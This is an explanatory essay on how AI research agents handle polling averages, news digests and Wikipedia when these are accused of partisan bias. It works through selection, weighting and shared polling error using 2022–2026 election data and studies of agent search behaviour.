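# How AI research agents should weigh aggregators accused of partisan bias

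## What aggregators are and how research agents use them

An aggregator is a source whose content is mainly a selection or combination of other sources. A website that averages election polls is an aggregator, and so is Wikipedia. Critics accuse many aggregators of favouring one political party. The best-known case is RealClearPolitics, which has averaged American polls since 2002. The dispute now matters for research agents, which are AI models that search the web, open pages and write an answer with citations. Someone who asks an agent which candidate leads a Senate race may receive an aggregator's figure without seeing its page.

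By their own account, few Americans use chatbots this way. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people in mid-October 2026, in which 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots to find information about the upcoming midterm elections. Of those users, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere, according to the news story *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Broader questions produce higher figures. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 11% get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who sometimes do. Many people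 also see AI answers without asking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes.

### From a question to an answer

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) models a research agent as a program that can search, fetch or stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a short excerpt. A fetch returns the text of one page. The agent alternates between searching and fetching until it stops and writes.

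A model first has to decide whether to search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that doesn't search has to answer from its training data, which for a live Senate race contains only old polls or none.

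If the model does search, it shortens the user's question to a query, usually of fewer than 15 words, and often sends several. Later queries include names, dates and places from earlier results, so the top results of the first search also affect the rest of the search. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes a common loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Some systems divide the work among several models. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents read the documents and pass on short excerpts with citations. These excerpts can easily leave out a note about method at the foot of a page.

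Much of what the agent finds never reaches the reader. Amani and colleagues also examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users. When ChatGPT searched, it sent about three queries per prompt, got back 43 URLs on average, and cited about four. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.4 retrieved a median of 12 documents per question and cited six.

How strictly an agent filters search results depends on the model. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models the same ten search results for each of five questions about the midterms, such as which party would win the Senate. On average, the Claude models cited between 6.4 and 7.3 of the ten results, and the GPT models cited between 2.6 and 3.1.

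The citations also don't fully record what went into an answer, so a reader who follows every link can still miss the page a number came from. Amani and colleagues compared claims with the retrieved pages and found that, on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by search results that the answer never cited.

### Why an agent ends up at an aggregator

To find out who leads a Senate race, an agent could open half a dozen polls, each with its own dates, sample and question wording, and work out how to combine them. It could also open an aggregator's page, where someone has already combined them into a single number. That number answers the question as the user asked it and fits into a search excerpt. The excerpts in Hagar's experiment contained the first 40 words of each article, which is enough for a candidate's name and margin but hardly enough to explain how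 the aggregator chose which polls to include.

Agents also sometimes rely on excerpts and overlook contradictions between sources. Yu and colleagues classified the failures in several agents' step-by-step logs. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, relied on excerpts instead of opening the underlying page in 20 of 100 difficult browsing tasks. When the task was to write a long report, one system overlooked contradictions or leaned too heavily on early or prominent sources in 10 of 100 cases, and another did so in 23. Newer models may well do better. But an aggregator makes overlooked contradictions hard to notice, because it has already merged the polls into one figure, and an agent that reads only that figure won't see where they disagree.

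Agents are probably also drawn to aggregators because they are well known. Amani and colleagues found that the pages agents cite come from more popular domains, according to a public ranking of websites, than the search results as a whole. They did not compare aggregators with other sites, so a preference for aggregators in particular is an inference, though a fairly safe one when the natural answer to a question is an average.

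The agent's answer is also an aggregate. The model picks a few sources out of dozens, gives some more room than others and chooses the words. An agent that relies on a polling average therefore adds its own choices to those of the aggregator's editors. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent for scientific literature that retrieves roughly 100 candidate papers and selects 25 to 30 for full reading. The agent's final text must show where papers disagree on a value instead of silently averaging them.

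### The kinds of aggregator

A polling average is one figure computed from several polls of the same contest. FiftyPlusOne, a site that publishes such averages, started one for the 2026 Senate race in Maine with only five polls. They ranged from a five-point lead for the Democrat, Jackson, to a two-point lead for the Republican senator, Susan Collins. The polls at both ends of that range came from the contest to replace the Democratic nominee, and candidates in that contest or groups supporting one sponsored them. The average started at a five-point lead for Jackson and gradually fell as polls better for Collins came in. With so few polls, each decision about which to include noticeably affects the average.

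A news digest collects stories rather than numbers. The Drudge Report, for example, consists almost entirely of links to other outlets' articles, under headlines its own editors write. An encyclopedia summarises published sources in prose, and Wikipedia's rules forbid editors from adding their own research. A bias rating labels an outlet as, for example, left, center or right. AllSides, which publishes such ratings, draws on reviewers' judgements and reader surveys. Hagar used its labels to balance the search results in the experiment.

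A meta-analysis is the scientific counterpart of these aggregators. It pools the results of earlier studies of the same question. Cochrane, an international network of medical researchers, publishes many of them. In a careful meta-analysis, the researchers specify in advance how they will find and select studies, then report each study's weight beside the pooled result. Anyone who doubts the result can remove a study and recalculate. Political aggregators vary widely in how much of this checking they allow.

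### Selection, weighting and framing

Bias can enter an aggregate through the choice of inputs (selection), through how much each input counts (weighting), and through the way the result is presented (framing). For a numerical aggregate the first two fit into one line. If the inputs are x₁ to xₙ and their weights are w₁ to wₙ, then

average = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Selection determines which x's appear in the sum, and weighting determines the w's. The two overlap, since giving an x a weight of zero is the same as excluding it. Framing is everything presented around the number, such as the headline, the color on the map, and the comparison with last month.

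Aggregators that don't use numbers make the same choices. The editor of a digest gives weight to a story by putting it at the top, and Wikipedia's editors give weight to a point of view by writing more sentences about it. Weighting sources equally is also a choice. 270toWin's *Forecasts Used to Create the 2026 Consensus Maps* explains that the site converts each forecaster's rating of a race into points and takes an unweighted average. This method is easy to understand and check, but it gives a forecaster with a poor record as much influence as one with a good record.

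To see how much can depend on this, suppose a Senate race has six polls. From oldest to newest, they put the Democrat ahead by 4, 3 and 2 points, then the Republican ahead by 1, 2 and 3. The three older polls have the larger samples. The two newest come from a party-aligned pollster, meaning one that works for, is tied to or openly favours a party, in this case the Republicans.

| Rule | Average |
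|---|---|
| All six polls count equally | Democrat +0.5 |
| Selection: leave out the party-aligned pollster | Democrat +2.0 |
| Selection: leave out the two oldest polls | Republican +1.0 |
| Weighting: the three newest polls count double | Republican +0.3 |
| Weighting: the three largest polls count double | Democrat +1.3 |

Which candidate leads depends on the rule used to combine the polls, and each rule here has a respectable reason behind it. Old polls go stale, large samples are more precise, and a firm that works for a party may have its own motives. Framing can then change the answer even when the calculation stays the same. The plain average puts the Democrat ahead by half a point. From the same six polls, one editor could accurately write that the Democrat leads the average, another that the race is too close to call, and a third that the Republican has led each of the last three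 polls.

This kind of bias is hard for a research agent to detect. The usual way to check a citation is to confirm that the cited page supports the sentence. Here it does, whichever aggregator the agent opened, and the polls are real and the arithmetic is correct. To notice the bias, the agent has to look at which polls the site included and how it combined them, or check a second aggregator that follows different rules.

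### Three things that "biased" can mean

People who call an aggregator biased may mean that it has a lean, a steady tilt towards one party in what it selects, says or reports. They usually have opinions in mind, such as the columns a site runs beside its polling average. They may instead mean a steady error, where the site's figures keep missing the truth in the same direction. Sometimes they have only noticed that the figures are often far off, which may just be noise, with misses about equally common in both directions.

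The way to tell steady error from noise is to keep the direction of each miss. The signed error is the estimate minus the outcome, so that, with margins counted as the Democrat's lead, a plus sign means the estimate was too kind to the Democrats. Here are three invented sites over four elections:

| Site | Opinions | Signed errors, in points | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
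| A | Strongly Republican | +1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | None | +3, +2, +4, +3 | +3 | 9.5 |
| C | None | +5, −4, −5, +4 | 0 | 20.5 |

Site A publishes opinions that lean towards one party, but its figures are the most accurate of the three. Site B publishes no opinions, but its figures always overstate support for the Democrats. That can happen without partisan intent, for instance if the pollsters it relies on have trouble reaching some Republican voters. Site C favours neither party, but its figures are the least accurate.

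The last column gives the mean squared error, which equals the square of the mean error plus the variance, a measure of how widely the errors scatter around their mean. For B that is 9 + 0.5, nearly all of it steady error, and for C it is 0 + 20.5, all of it noise. Averaging C with other noisy sites helps if their errors are independent, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging B with sites that make the same mistake doesn't reduce its three-point error, but an agent that knew the size of that error could subtract it. A's figures need no correction, although the opinions printed next to them would still be a poor guide to the race.

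These properties can also occur together. An editor with strong opinions may include the polls they like, which creates a steady error in the average. Supporting a claim that this has happened takes figures from several elections. In Maine in 2020, as FiftyPlusOne reminded its readers, the Democratic challenger Sara Gideon led Collins by 8 points in the polls on the eve of the election, and Collins won. That race alone cannot show whether the polls had a steady error towards the Democrats or were just badly off that year.

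## Selection: which sources an aggregator lets in

Every aggregator leaves out most of what it could have used. A polling average may exclude polls that a campaign paid for, and a news digest links to a few dozen of the thousands of articles that appear in a day. The selection effect is the aggregate of the included inputs minus the aggregate of all the inputs that could have been included. Outsiders can rarely calculate it in full because they don't have the complete list, but they can run a leave-out test, which means recomputing the aggregate without the disputed inputs to see how far it moves.

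For a plain average, the answer depends on two quantities. Let s be the share of the inputs that are in dispute, D their average, and R the average of the rest. Then

average of everything = s × D + (1 − s) × R,

and the distance between that figure and R, the figure without the disputed inputs, is

shift = s × (D − R).

In the invented Senate race above, a party-aligned pollster supplied two of the six polls, so s is one third. Its polls showed an average Republican lead of 2.5 points, and the other four showed an average Democratic lead of 2 points, a gap of 4.5 points. Removing the firm's polls moves the overall average by a third of that gap, or 1.5 points. Disputed inputs therefore have little influence if they are few or if they agree with the rest.

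### Republican-aligned polls in 2024

Flooding means releasing many polls that favour one side, which may move an average. Some Democrats have accused Republican-aligned firms of it since the 2022 midterms. Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, calls Rasmussen, Trafalgar and InsiderAdvantage the worst offenders. It complains that they disclose little about their methods, act as if they wanted to shape elections, and have extreme house effects. (A house effect is a pollster's usual distance from other pollsters who measure the same thing at the same time.)

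Critics can quote one pollster that appeared to take credit for moving an average. In September 2024 FiveThirtyEight, then a leading publisher of polling averages, showed North Carolina moving from Kamala Harris to Donald Trump. When a Trump supporter celebrated on X, the Republican-friendly pollster Quantus Insights replied, "You're welcome." The New Republic's *“Red Wave” Redux* reports both the exchange and Quantus's later denial that it had meant to move the average.

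A firm's polls affect an average in the same way whatever the firm intends. McKown-Dawson (2024), in *Are Republican pollsters “flooding the zone?”*, an article for Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin, set out two conditions for flooding to work. The Republican-aligned firms' polls must be more favourable to Republicans than other polls, and the average must fail to correct for this. To check the first condition, McKown-Dawson split the national polls from the first half of October 2024 using a list of 27 Republican-aligned firms by Simon Rosenberg, the Democratic strategist who had pressed the charge of flooding hardest.

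Trump won the national two-party vote by 1.5 points, as Morris (2026) notes in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. We can use that result to calculate signed errors for the three groups, where a plus sign again means an overestimate of Democratic support.

| Polls in the plain average | Harris's lead | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 3.0 | +4.5 |
| Republican-aligned firms only | 2.0 | +3.5 |
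| All other firms | 3.4 | +4.9 |

The first condition held, though weakly. The aligned firms were 1.4 points more favourable to Trump than the rest and, judging by the figures, supplied about three in ten of the polls, so they moved the average 0.4 points towards him. Leaving them out would have made the average slightly less accurate. Some voters may have changed their minds in the last three weeks, but a late swing would add the same amount to all three errors.

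The leave-out test measures how much influence the disputed inputs have, but an agent can tell only from the outcome whether that influence did harm.

The second condition mostly failed. Silver Bulletin gives weaker pollsters less weight and adjusts for house effects, and McKown-Dawson found that its rivals did something similar. The aggregators differed considerably in which polls they admitted. VoteHub used only high-quality nonpartisan polls, Split Ticket excluded Rasmussen and Trafalgar, and FiveThirtyEight accepted four firms that Silver Bulletin excluded. Yet in Pennsylvania, Harris led by 0.6 points in Silver Bulletin's average, by 0.7 in FiveThirtyEight's and VoteHub's, and by 1 in Split Ticket's. Nationally and in the battleground states, every rival was within half a point of Silver Bulletin.

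Trump won Pennsylvania, so the aggregators had all shown the wrong candidate ahead. Their agreement is good evidence that the choice of polls made little difference that month, but not that the polls were accurate, because an error shared by most pollsters will affect the average whichever selection rule an aggregator uses.

A week later the choice of polls did make a difference there. The New Republic counted 19 Pennsylvania polls conducted in October up to the 22nd. Eleven came from firms that were right-leaning or working for right-wing news outlets, and had Trump ahead by an average of 1 point. Seven came from nonideological pollsters and had Harris ahead by an average of about 1.7. The magazine put the last one, by AtlasIntel, in neither group. A plain average of the 18 classified polls is almost exactly a tie, so leaving out the eleven moves it more than a point and a half toward Harris.

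The aligned firms moved FiveThirtyEight's published average less, by around 0.8 points, as calculated by G. Elliott Morris, who ran the site at the time. The two calculations don't cover exactly the same polls, but it looks as if the site's weights and corrections removed about half the effect. The remaining shift still changed the leader. The published average had Trump ahead by 0.3 points, and without the aligned firms Harris would have led by about 0.5. A research agent using the average to report who was winning Pennsylvania would have named a different candidate if the site had excluded those firms.

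The aggregators reply that a lead of that size means nothing either way. Lakshya Jain, a co-founder of Split Ticket, told the magazine that going from half a point up to half a point down matters much less than people believe. Jain also argued for keeping the polls, because having more of them makes it easier to follow how a race moves, and because deciding which polls are slanted but usable and which are worthless is also open to bias. Still, Jain called it defensible to exclude low-quality Republican firms, and Split Ticket does exclude a few.

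The result of a leave-out test also depends on who draws up the list. Rosenberg's 27 firms included Echelon Insights, which both Silver Bulletin and FiveThirtyEight rated highly. Split Ticket's *Are GOP-Leaning Pollsters Biasing The Averages?* used a different rule, keeping only nonpartisan polls from firms with at least two of FiveThirtyEight's three stars. All of Split Ticket's 2024 averages then stayed the same or moved towards Trump, the opposite of what Morris had found in Pennsylvania. This may be because Split Ticket had already excluded firms such as Trafalgar from its averages, and because a quality threshold can also remove weak polls that favour Democrats. Someone who knows only that an analyst "took out the Republican polls" can't tell which of these tests the analyst ran.

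### The Senate polls of 2022

Before the 2022 midterms, many commentators expected a Republican "red wave" that never came. Polls of Senate races had moved about 3.5 points towards the Republicans in the final weeks, as Republican-aligned firms released many surveys. To estimate how much of that shift was due to those firms, Split Ticket compared FiveThirtyEight's average for each Senate race over the last two weeks with a simple average of the nonpartisan polls alone.

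Across all the races, FiveThirtyEight's figures were 0.3 points more Republican than the nonpartisan polling average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The largest gap was 2.4 points, in Pennsylvania, the only Senate race in which the two averages disagreed about the leader. FiveThirtyEight had the Republican, Mehmet Oz, ahead by 0.5 points, while the nonpartisan polls had the Democrat, John Fetterman, ahead by 1.9. Fetterman won by about five points. In Wisconsin, where Democratic donors gave up on their candidate, Mandela Barnes, the nonpartisan polls were less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's average.

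This comparison changes both the set of polls and their weights, so it isn't strictly a leave-out test. FiveThirtyEight weighted polls by date and quality, while the nonpartisan average weighted them equally. Some of the 2.4-point gap in Pennsylvania may therefore come from the weights. A clean test would keep FiveThirtyEight's weights and remove only the partisan polls.

Even so, the study explains how both camps can cite 2022. Flooding had little effect in the average race, but it probably changed which candidate led the polling average in one of the country's most closely watched races. The formula predicts this because the share of aligned polls and their distance from the others both vary by state. To find out whether flooding affects a particular average, an agent has to run the test on that race rather than rely on the national result.

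Split Ticket also found that the averages had been slightly more accurate before the late polls arrived. FiveThirtyEight's final Senate averages were 0.5 points less accurate than its earlier ones, and RealClearPolitics' were 1.8 points less accurate. In Florida, Iowa and Ohio, though, the move to the right improved the averages, because the earlier polls had overstated Democratic support.

RealClearPolitics also averages only some of the recent polls, and Split Ticket says it typically chooses those most favourable to Republicans. A leave-out test can't check this charge, because it only removes polls already in the average. To test it, someone would have to collect every poll of the race from the same period, add the missing ones to the average and see how far it moved. Split Ticket made the charge without publishing such a comparison.

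### The 2026 midterms

In 2026, Republican-affiliated firms dominated the polling of some Senate races, the situation Rosenberg had warned about. But a week before the election, *Will Republican Pollsters Try to Skew the Final Averages?* (Scher, 2026) reported that these firms' polls weren't diverging from those of unaffiliated firms and hadn't diverged much in past elections. If D and R are nearly equal, even a very large share of aligned polls can't move the average.

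One reason may be that pollsters had begun to adjust their samples in similar ways. Political Wire's *The Polls Have Been Unusually Similar* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* analysis of 27 races, which found that the polls in 13 of them varied less than the newspaper would normally expect. Many firms now ask people how they voted in 2024 and adjust the sample until its mix of Trump and Harris voters resembles the 2024 electorate. This makes poll results more similar, whoever conducts the polls, and can also make them wrong in the same way.

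The polls erred together, this time in the Republicans' favour. Morris found that Democrats beat the averages of the last three weeks by 3.5 points, the first time since 2012 that the polls had underestimated the party overall. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. Morris mainly blames the models that pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote. In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, Keeter (2026) checked the final averages of RealClearPolitics, Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne in 27 races and also found that the polls had generally understated the Democrats.

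In the races with the biggest errors, RealClearPolitics' misses were not clearly larger than other people's, though they should have been if it had been picking Republican-friendly polls. In *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, Stevenson (2026) used early counts and found that RealClearPolitics' final averages understated the Democrats by 9.5 points in the Texas Senate race, 9.4 in Georgia and 8.6 in North Carolina. Morris used FiftyPlusOne's database of public polls and puts the misses in those races at about 9, almost 10 and about 9 points.

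The choice of polls still mattered in Texas. RealClearPolitics had the Democrat, James Talarico, ahead by 2.6 points. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the final polls by YouGov, AtlasIntel and the *New York Times* with Siena had him ahead by 4, 5.9 and 7.1. An average of just those three would have been about 3 points closer to the result than RealClearPolitics, but still more than 6 points short. The right three are also easy to choose in hindsight, and Emerson, another well-known pollster, missed badly in Texas.

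No one seems to have published a comparison of how aligned polls and other polls did against the 2026 results. Stevenson's second article comes closest, ranking five pollsters by their final surveys in six close Senate races. It includes one of the accused firms, InsiderAdvantage, which missed by an average of 4.88 points over four races. That was worse than the *Times* and Siena (2.10) but better than Emerson (7.15).

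All four of InsiderAdvantage's misses understated the Democrat, as did all five of YouGov's. In the three states both firms polled (Iowa, Kansas and Ohio), InsiderAdvantage's signed errors average −5.1 points and YouGov's −3.5. InsiderAdvantage was thus about 1.6 points further to the right, but YouGov shared most of its error. Timing may explain part of the 1.6-point difference, since InsiderAdvantage finished its Kansas poll on October 14 and its Iowa poll on October 22. VoteHub grades InsiderAdvantage's record an A and YouGov's a B, so an aggregator that admitted polls by those grades would include a pollster that Talking Points Memo regards as one of the worst offenders.

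Republican-leaning polls hurt the averages a little in 2022, helped a little in 2024 and probably hurt again in 2026. Three elections can suggest a pattern but not establish it. These results are what we would expect if the Republican-leaning firms were always a point or so to the right of the others. They would look more accurate when the industry overstates the Democrats and less accurate when it understates them. An aggregator that admits or drops these firms based on their last performance is assuming that the industry's next error will be in the same direction as its last.

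### Counting the links in a news digest

News digests can't be checked against election results, so researchers count their links instead. AllSides, the rating organisation, has done this twice for the RealClearPolitics homepage, using its own labels for the outlets, and reports the results in *RealClearPolitics (Aggregator)*.

| AllSides' rating of the outlet | January 2023 (622 articles) | July 2025 (315 articles) |
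|---|---|---|
| Left | 13% | 23% |
| Lean Left | 18% | 11% |
| Center | 22% | 14% |
| Lean Right | 20% | 21% |
| Right | 15% | 22% |
| Sum | 88% | 91% |

In 2025, 43% of the articles AllSides counted on RealClearPolitics came from outlets on the right and 34% from outlets on the left. *RealClearPolitics Bias* (Ashcraft, 2026), AllSides' own account of the count, reports that most other news aggregators draw more from the left. AllSides still kept its rating of the site's aggregation at Center and moved its score only from 0.16 to 0.17.

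The 2025 shares add up to 91%. A note on the page attributes the gap to rounding, but rounding five figures can remove at most 2.5 points. A misprint is also unlikely, because the changes since 2023 that AllSides reports match the two columns exactly, and the 2023 column adds up to less than 100% too. The missing articles, about 28 of 315, probably came from outlets that have no rating. AllSides listed 10% of outlets as "Not Rated" in a related count from 2023, but it has not confirmed that the same group is missing here. The two sides would be level at 43% if all the missing articles came from outlets on the left, and the right would lead 52% to 34% if they all came from outlets on the right.

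Removing a single source can change which side leads in a count like this. In 2023, 219 articles came from the right and 198 from the left. The *Washington Examiner*, which AllSides then rated Lean Right, supplied 6% of all the links, or about 37 articles. Without it, the right has about 182 articles and the left is ahead.

Between the two counts, the share of links to outlets rated Left or Right, the two ends of the scale, also rose from 28% to 45%. If each article scores −2 when its outlet is rated Left, −1 for Lean Left, 0 for Center, +1 for Lean Right and +2 for Right, the average in 2025 is +0.09. RealClearPolitics is almost perfectly centred by this measure, although it leans right by nine points in a simple count of sides. The measures differ because the articles from the left came mostly from outlets rated Left, while those from the right were evenly split between Lean Right and Right.

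Some of the movement may come from changes in outlets' ratings, which alter the count even if the digest's editors keep linking to the same pages. AllSides rated the *New York Post* Lean Right in 2023, when the paper supplied 5% of the links. By 2025, AllSides rated the paper's opinion section Right, and that section was among the five most frequent sources.

Whether a digest counts as balanced depends on the baseline, which is the mix that a study treats as neutral. The simplest baseline is equal numbers from left and right, which people assume when they say that a digest "leans" because 43 is more than 34. Another is what the press as a whole publishes. If outlets on the left produce more political articles, a digest that picked at random would lean left, and one with equal numbers would overrepresent the right. This could explain the tilt of the other aggregators, but so could editors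 who prefer the left. A third baseline is audience size, so that an outlet with twice as many readers gets twice as many links. An editor who simply links to the best report on each story has no reason to end up with equal shares.

No single mix of sources is correct for every digest. A polling average has to predict a number that will eventually be known, but a digest can serve readers who want a debate, a sample of the press, or the day's best reporting. Equal shares of left and right suit a debate, which is a fair description of what RealClearPolitics tries to offer. In a 2020 review, AllSides' panel found that the site's homepage often put opposing opinion pieces next to each other. An agent can report that the site links to more outlets on the right than on the left, but to call the site biased, it would have to say which mix it had expected.

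### Wikipedia's list of sources

Wikipedia's written rules require articles to rest on reliable published sources, and its editors keep a public list of verdicts on the outlets they argue about most often. The main verdicts are generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable and deprecated. Editors should normally not cite a deprecated source, and the software warns anyone who tries. In 2017 the *Daily Mail* became the first major newspaper to be deprecated. Volunteer editors reach the verdicts in open discussions, where the quality of an argument is supposed to count for more than the number of people making it. They also judge aggregators, and have removed the RealClearPolitics average from an article on election polls.

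The list of reliable sources also affects how much space an article gives each side of a dispute. Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires editors to give each point of view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. If ten outlets cover a dispute and split five to five, but editors have ruled three outlets on one side unreliable, the remaining sources split five to two. A writer who follows the rule faithfully will then give one side more than twice as much space. So a lean in the list could carry over into an article even if the editors writing it are neutral.

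Elon Musk, who calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", argues that because it accepts the established media as valid sources, it becomes an extension of their propaganda. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites more measured criticism. It points to earlier research which found that Wikipedia associates right-of-centre public figures with somewhat more negative language than left-of-centre ones, and to an argument that both its editors and the authors they cite come from too narrow a range of groups.

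Wikipedia's defenders reply that the verdicts concern fact-checking and corrections, and that an outlet's politics is not a reason to exclude it. They can point to left-wing sites that editors have deprecated, such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. These cases show that being on the left doesn't protect an outlet, but not that editors apply the same standard to both sides. Counting the excluded outlets wouldn't show that either, because if more of them are on the right, those outlets may have worse records or the editors may be harsher on them. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring accuracy independently of Wikipedia's editors, then checking whether outlets with equal records get equal verdicts.

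A leave-out test would be harder still, because it would mean letting the excluded outlets back in and rewriting the articles. In October 2025, Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok. Grokipedia is a little like such a test, but a poor one for source selection, because the author changes along with the sources and earlier researchers found that much of it derives from Wikipedia. It does show how another encyclopedia treats the same people.

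### Four models judge two encyclopedias

Vlahos and colleagues compared the two encyclopedias' articles about politicians. They began with 9,752 people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023, and used experts' scores of political parties to place each person on nine scales, such as economic right-wing views and support for LGBT equality. They kept only the people with a usable article in both encyclopedias, which left 1,394 pairs of articles.

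Four language models (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) then rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician (−2) to strongly biased in favour (+2). The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's own rule does, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. To check, the researchers repeated the ratings for 100 pairs without the definition, and 86% of the ratings were identical.

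On average the judges called 39% of the Grokipedia articles biased and 30% of the Wikipedia articles, more often in the politician's favour than against. The average hides very large differences between them:

| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% | 19.5 |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% | 4.4 |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 |
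| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% | 5.5 |

All four judges, including Grok, found Wikipedia more neutral, so the choice of judge did not affect which encyclopedia came out ahead. It did matter a great deal for almost any other question. Claude rated about a third of Wikipedia's articles on politicians as neutral, while DeepSeek rated nine in ten as neutral. That 55-point spread is far wider than any judge's gap between the encyclopedias. The panel is itself an aggregate, so the leave-out test also applies to it. Without Claude, the average gap between the encyclopedias falls from 9.2 points to 5.8.

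The researchers next estimated how the ratings vary with the views of a politician's party. Grokipedia articles were rated 0.22 higher when the party was one standard deviation further to the economic right, and about 0.10 lower when it was more supportive of LGBT equality. In Wikipedia, economic views had no detectable effect, while support for LGBT equality raised the rating by 0.08 and openness to immigration raised it by 0.04. An increase of 0.08 is equivalent to moving one article in 13 up one step on the rating scale. The nine measures of party views together explained 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's ratings and 22% in Grokipedia's.

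This supports a limited version of the charge against Wikipedia. The judges detected a slight tilt towards socially liberal politicians in Wikipedia, but no tilt on economics. They detected a larger tilt in the opposite direction in the encyclopedia that xAI offered as the neutral alternative.

The strength of this evidence depends on the models used as judges. Vlahos and colleagues chose four different models because earlier studies had found that most leading models lean left of centre, and they take Grok's rating of its own encyclopedia as a sign that the bias lies in the articles. The rating is good evidence that Grok didn't favour its own work. But if all four models learned from much the same text, a good deal of it probably Wikipedia, they could share an error that using several models wouldn't remove. The researchers have not yet compared the ratings with those of human readers. The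 models rated the tone of finished articles, so a tilt could come from the choice of sources, the writing, or a politician's actual record. The sample consists of government members from many countries, while the loudest complaints about Wikipedia concern American politics.

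## Weighting: how an average is computed

Once a site has chosen its polls, it decides how much each one counts and whether to adjust any of them before averaging. RealClearPolitics does very little weighting or adjustment, while its best-known rivals do a great deal. Neither approach removes the error the polls share, which in some years accounts for almost all of the difference between the average and the election result.

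### What averaging removes

A poll's signed error has three parts:

error = B + h + e.

B is the error shared by every poll of the race, h is the firm's house effect, and e is sampling noise, which depends on who happened to answer. House effects average zero across firms because B already includes any error the firms have in common.

Now average n polls from n different firms. The error of the average is B plus the mean of the h's plus the mean of the e's. If house effects and noise are independent from poll to poll, with variances σₕ² and σₑ², their means have variances σₕ²/n and σₑ²/n. B is the same in every poll, so it doesn't shrink. Adding the square of B to these variances gives

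mean squared error = B² + (σₕ² + σₑ²)/n.

Suppose the shared error is 3 points, house effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. A random sample of 1,100 people produces about that much noise in a candidate's lead. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Number of polls | Typical error if B = 3 | Typical error if B = 0 |
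|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Going from one poll to ten reduces the error by 1.5 points, but the next ninety polls reduce it by only 0.2. Adding more polls never gets the error below 3 points. Ten polls from a single firm have a typical error of 3.7 points, which is worse than ten from different firms, because polls from one firm all have the same house effect.

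Unequal weights don't reduce B either. After the site divides by their sum, the weights add up to 1, so a 3-point error in every poll is still a 3-point error in any weighted average of them.

### How large the shared error is

Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, a 2025 report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, give two figures for each presidential election since 2000. One is the average miss of a single poll, ignoring direction. The other is the average signed error, which is also the error of a plain average of the same polls. These are the figures for national polls from the last two weeks of each campaign, where a plus sign means that the polls overstated the Democrat:

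| Election | Average miss of one poll | Signed error of the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | −3.3 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | +1.4 |
| 2008 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | −3.0 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | +1.0 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | +3.7 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | +2.5 |

In 2008 the polls missed in both directions, and a plain average of them was almost exactly right. In 2024 nearly all of them missed in the same direction, so averaging 60 results from 36 firms reduced the error by a tenth of a point. Over the seven elections, the average had a mean absolute error of 2.1 points, but its mean signed error was only +0.3 because misses in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

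Other offices show a similar pattern. Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* calculation that polls overstated one party or the other by an average of 2 points across 14 election cycles. The largest overstatement was 4.7 points in 2020, followed by 3 in 2016 and 2.9 in 2024. It was below 1 point in the 2018 and 2022 midterms.

These are averages over many races, so an error towards the Democrats in one state can offset an error towards the Republicans in another. Within a single race the shared error is usually larger. According to *Survey Statistics* (2026), *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, estimated it using 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014. It averaged about 2 points of a candidate's support, or about 4 points on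 the lead. The 3 points in the example above are therefore fairly ordinary.

In 2026, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, the fourth-largest miss in Morris's data, which go back to 1998. Corrected averages also missed. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Silver Bulletin's final average had Democrats 8.9 points ahead in the national House vote, while early counts pointed to a win of about 13.

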